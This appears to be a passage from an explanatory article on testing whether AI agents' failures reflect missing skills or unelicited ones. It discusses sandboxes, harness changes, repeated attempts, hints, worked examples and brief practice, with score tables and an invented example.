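Some failures disappear without any training, which shows that the agent already had the necessary skill. For example, GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 after a change of harness. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) found similar effects from giving models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where they could run programs, edit files and use the internet.

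| Model | Subject | Without sandbox | With sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mathematics | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Following instructions | 59.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | Biomedicine | 55.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 46.0 | 32.5 |

One task asked for three sentences with the same number of characters and no words in common. A model wrote a short program to count the characters and find repeated words, then revised its sentences until they passed. It could have written that program without the sandbox but couldn't have run it. But not every gain is evidence of unused ability, because a model with internet access can also look up facts it doesn't know.

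The small Qwen model did worse with the sandbox, so having tools isn't enough if a model can't use them well. Cheng and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train models in the sandbox on general reading tasks, with the background material stored in files the models had to find and open. They report that weaker models then did better with the sandbox than without it, and that the training also helped with software engineering. The models also improved without the sandbox, which suggests they had learned more than how to operate it.

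For a particular agent, the simplest test is to allow many attempts at each failed goal. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, so an agent that fails all 64 probably has a chance below 5%.

A rare success can also be luck. An agent that picks at random from eight actions will produce any particular two-action sequence once in 64 attempts on average. The investigator should therefore give a random agent the same number of attempts and check whether the tested agent's successful episodes follow a sensible plan.

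Mehta and colleagues also compared the agent's scores before and after training, with both one attempt and four attempts per task. If training had only made existing abilities more reliable, extra attempts should have helped the starting model catch up. But on the held-out office tasks, the difference was 18 points with one attempt and 21 with four, and on Toolathlon it was about 10 points either way. The two sets of scores come from different evaluations, and it is unclear how the four attempts were combined, so this is only weak evidence that the agent learned something new.

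A hint can reveal a skill that the agent has but doesn't apply. If an agent in Little-Zoo leaves the lion unfed, the investigator could add "animals need food to grow" to the instruction. A higher success rate would suggest that the agent could already carry out the steps. The hint might also have supplied missing knowledge, so the investigator should first ask the agent separately what a baby lion needs. An irrelevant sentence of the same length is a useful control, because any change to the prompt can alter the agent's behaviour.

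Worked examples are more informative than hints, but they also give away more of the solution. An example should come from a different held-out goal, and its steps shouldn't solve the goal under test. If the agent succeeds only after seeing a nearly identical solution, it may be copying.

Hints, examples and repeated attempts don't require access to the agent's weights, so outsiders can use them on commercial models. Brief practice requires training the agent. The investigator might let it practise on 10 of 40 held-out goals and test it on the other 30, keeping near-duplicates of the practice goals out of the test set. Two controls make the result easier to interpret. In this invented example, each row has 200 practice episodes.

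| Version | Practises on | Success on test goals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 10 held-out goals | 60% | 88% |
| Trained agent | Goals it had already practised | 60% | 61% |
| Starting model | 10 held-out goals | 20% | 30% |

Extra training on old goals hardly helped, so the improvement came from practising the new ones. The trained agent also gained much more than the starting model did, so its earlier training had prepared it for these goals. A similar experiment replaced all the goals in Little-Zoo, but it measured how quickly agents learned the new goals, not how well they did on other goals they still hadn't practised.

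Fast recovery doesn't prove that the agent already had the ability. Model A's rise from near zero to 34.4% in WebShop took only 20 training steps, but at the study's usual 128 episodes per step, that is 2,560 episodes, enough to learn something new. Running many attempts at each test goal before practice begins helps show whether the ability was already there. If the agent in the example had already reached nearly 90% of the test goals at least once in 20 attempts, practice probably made an existing ability more reliable. If it had never reached some of them and succeeds every time afterwards, it more likely learned a missing step during the 200 practice episodes.
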